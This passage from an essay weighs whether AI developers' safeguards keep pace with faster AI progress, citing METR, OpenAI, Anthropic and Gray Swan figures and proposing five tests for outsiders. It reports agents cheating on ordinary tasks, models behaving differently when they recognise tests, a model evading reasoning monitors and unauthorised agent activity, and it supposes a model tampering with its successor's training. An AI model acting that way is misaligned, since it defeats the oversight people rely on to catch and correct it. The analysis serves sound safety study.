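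Such estimates also depend on where the analyst divides "before" from "after". *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Claude Mythos Preview, cites two earlier figures from Anthropic. Growth sped up 1.86 times with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, because a single large jump then made up most of the "after" period. METR had more models to work with, including three unreleased ones, and Rodriguez reports that nearly every version of its analysis gave a speedup of about two times.

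Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, so the company may partly have been catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced by it. METR itself raised further doubts. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the finding may apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade, and not to messier work. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But the index can also miss progress. Its mathematics scores are rising barely faster than before, although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

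OpenAI's figures show a much smaller speedup. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, against the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, and the comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the two indexes differ. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace. Anthropic has probably sped up by a factor of between 1.4 (Ord's figure) and 2 (METR's), which is enough to make its safety work considerably harder.

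Another measure of capability is how long a task an AI agent can finish alone, based on the time a person would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for the company's own research. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

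These percentages describe the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents, and that choice may have changed as the agents improved. If researchers learned to give agents only the tasks they do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If they gave agents harder work within the same range of hours, the success rate would understate the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. An outside group could avoid it by giving every new model the same tasks, but this would work only until the best models could do nearly all of them.

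### Are the safeguards keeping up?

Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any of its main research areas. Most other companies publish nothing comparable. But the 77% figure measures effort, and the AI activity that needs supervision grew much faster. iXBT reports that agents' working time per researcher rose from 4 hours to about 46 hours per calendar day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) places this increase between May and October. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only checking this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

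AI might close the gap by helping with safety research too. So far, OpenAI's staff describe it helping more with capabilities research. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pretraining said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. Those working on safety monitoring and the later stages of training attributed every idea they named to people. These are a few researchers' recollections, and agents may still save safety staff a lot of time on routine work. But anyone hoping that AI will speed up safety research first would want to see the opposite pattern.

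The clearest improvement is in the time OpenAI takes to notice unauthorised activity, which fell from eleven days in July to 15 minutes in September. Part of that gain can't be repeated, because it came from switching on monitoring that OpenAI already had.

Cheating is harder to follow over time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using private test scenarios that developers can't train on. In results from one week in November, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A low rate is therefore achievable, but at least one leading company has released models well above it. One week's results can't show whether cheating is becoming rarer with each generation of models. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 400 cheating runs out of 50,000, although most cheating on ordinary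 tasks is far less serious than breaking into another company.

Two other measures have worsened. Anthropic's models more often recognise when they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes evades monitors of its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. METR's fairly reassuring view in the spring relied partly on such monitors. If the reasoning becomes less informative, a company may catch fewer complicated plans even while its monitors catch more simple ones.

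| Measure | Latest change or result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress on benchmarks | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| OpenAI agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks | From 23% to 46% | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's work on safety and alignment | Up 77% | OpenAI |
| Time OpenAI took to detect unauthorised agent activity | From eleven days to 15 minutes | OpenAI |
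| Test transcripts in which recognising the test affected Claude's choices | 32% for Opus 5, 43% for Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| Agents cheating on ordinary tasks | 0.8% to 18.6% in November, depending on the model | Gray Swan |

Gray Swan wrote and ran its own tests. Every other figure in the table depends on data from the company it describes. Anthropic will also grade itself on its safety roadmap. A good grade would show that it had finished the planned work, which may or may not have lowered the risk.

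Nobody can calculate gs from measures like these. The closest thing to a direct measurement is Anthropic raising its own risk rating from "very low" to "low". If the risk rose, gs was above 1 over that period, but the earlier rating may simply have been too optimistic, in which case the change is not evidence about gs.

### Five tests for outsiders

The product can't be measured directly, so outsiders have to judge progress by events they can observe. The five tests below would be hard to pass without real progress, and each has a result that would clearly count as failure.

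| Test | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| The company states a risk tolerance, with a probability, a size of harm and a period | It uses only words such as "acceptable", or changes the figure after seeing a result |
| Outsiders can reproduce its risk estimate | Reviewers can't see the evidence, or get answers more than ten times apart |
| Safeguards are proven before the capability arrives | A model crosses a threshold while the matching safeguard is still a plan |
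| The company holds back a model that fails a test | It loosens the test, or withholds the model from customers and keeps using it for its own research |
| Every leading developer is covered | One company near the frontier refuses, or the companies' separate limits add up to too much |

No leading company passes the first test. SaferAI graded twelve frameworks, and all of them scored below 25% for stating a risk tolerance. A company could pass tomorrow by publishing a sentence such as "we accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that our agents cause more than 1,000 deaths". The company might set the figure too high or not know whether it was meeting it. But people could then debate the figure and easily see if the company later changed it.

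Passing the second test requires access to unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed one chapter of Anthropic's February risk report using five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A second team with only the public report could not have repeated the review. Government testers also have incomplete access. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in September that it had not shared Mythos 5.1 with security bodies outside the United States, which include Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had, however, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. A fair trial would give two separate teams the same unredacted evidence and publish both estimates, even if the evidence stayed secret.

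The estimate also needs a margin for error, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. That threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and Anthropic said in its August report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it worked with Anthropic's private numbers. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, nobody could know whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though Ajeya Cotra of METR read the results as showing that it already had. A company that intends to act at 2 should start acting when the upper end of the range reaches 2.

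Progress on the timing test was poor in 2026. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. Its 14-day wait before using new models in research came later that month, after the threshold had been crossed. Safety researchers outside the company were also surprised. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists can be that far off, safeguards need to be ready well before a threshold is expected to be met.

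OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. An automated researcher working under human direction would fall short of that, and OpenAI says its reports on research speed don't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. Still, outsiders can reasonably expect to see controls tested against agents as capable as the planned researcher before OpenAI relies on them. If OpenAI can show only another plan for future safeguards in March 2028, it will not have made adequate progress.

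OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example so far of a company passing the fourth test, at least where customers are concerned. But withholding a model from customers can do little to prevent loss of control, as Anthropic's unreleased models show. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October, and that unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration METR described. A company passes the test for loss of control only if it also restricts the model's work on the company's own systems.

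Adequate progress has to extend across frontier developers, which no company can achieve alone. METR's spring study of rogue deployments covered four companies, and its autumn study of research speed covered one. Public tests of finished models have broader coverage. In a Gray Swan competition in November, volunteers tried to break the safeguards of 24 models and succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the strongest and 11.4% against the weakest. Someone looking for dangerous help can choose the weakest model. But such competitions don't examine what companies do with their internal agents, which remains largely unexamined at xAI and the leading Chinese developers.

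### Could company practice ever be enough?

People who accept all this evidence still disagree about where it leads. Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he considers it a mistake to treat that chance as fixed. He believes steady work can make the risk very small if the industry slows down enough to do it. In the formula, slowing down lowers g and gives researchers time to lower s.

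The history of other technologies partly supports Amodei. Flying became very safe through decades of engineering, and nobody had to solve every problem before the first passenger flight. The quick improvement in OpenAI's monitoring after July is a small example of the same process. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That promise would be more credible if Anthropic described in advance what evidence would lead it to that conclusion. The five tests could be a starting point.

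But aviation engineers learned from many crashes, and MIRI argues that people may not get a second chance with superintelligence. Most current safeguards depend on people or weaker AI systems being able to check what a model does. A system far more capable than its checkers could give them work they can't judge, or hide what it was doing. The safeguard factor s might look excellent for years and then collapse, because the safeguards had only been used on models that people could outwit.

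Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, shares much of this concern. He said that the company had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that it is getting harder to understand exactly how capable AI is, and that a system could be very dangerous without surpassing people at everything. Neither concludes that companies should give up, but MIRI wants an international agreement to stop development because it doesn't expect a plan to arrive in time.

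The disagreement between Amodei and MIRI is partly about whether handling today's models prepares companies to handle later ones. A company could gather evidence on this by publishing detailed predictions of each new model's behaviour before training it, including how often it would cheat, recognise tests or evade monitors. Outsiders could then compare the predictions with the results. Consistently accurate predictions would support Amodei's view, while repeated surprises would support MIRI's. The past year had several surprises, including agents that organised themselves on a message board. Even after a run of accurate predictions, later ones could fail once models became much more capable than their overseers, so this evidence would reassure people only about the next model or two.

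Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the companies are the right place to look for safety. They have long argued that whether an AI system does harm depends heavily on the setting where people use it, so most of the defences belong outside the model and the company that built it. For biological weapons, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, it means finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them. For AI agents, it means strict limits on what a bank or power company lets them do. In the new introduction to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call the focus on superintelligence and existential risk "actively counterproductive" to a broader idea of safety.

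Their position is most convincing for the risks that companies' own safeguards handle worst. Outside defences protect against careless developers and open models that nobody can recall, and they don't require anyone to trust a risk report. The Hugging Face attack partly supports their position, since the victim contained it before OpenAI noticed, but only after agents had run code on dozens of servers.

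Outside defences also need time. If AI can find software flaws faster than hospitals and water companies can repair them, the defenders fall further behind each month, and slower frontier development would help them as much as it helps safety researchers. Some dangers, however, arise entirely inside the company. A misaligned model that tampered with its successor's training would do so on the company's own computers, where only the company, or someone it had let in, could catch it.
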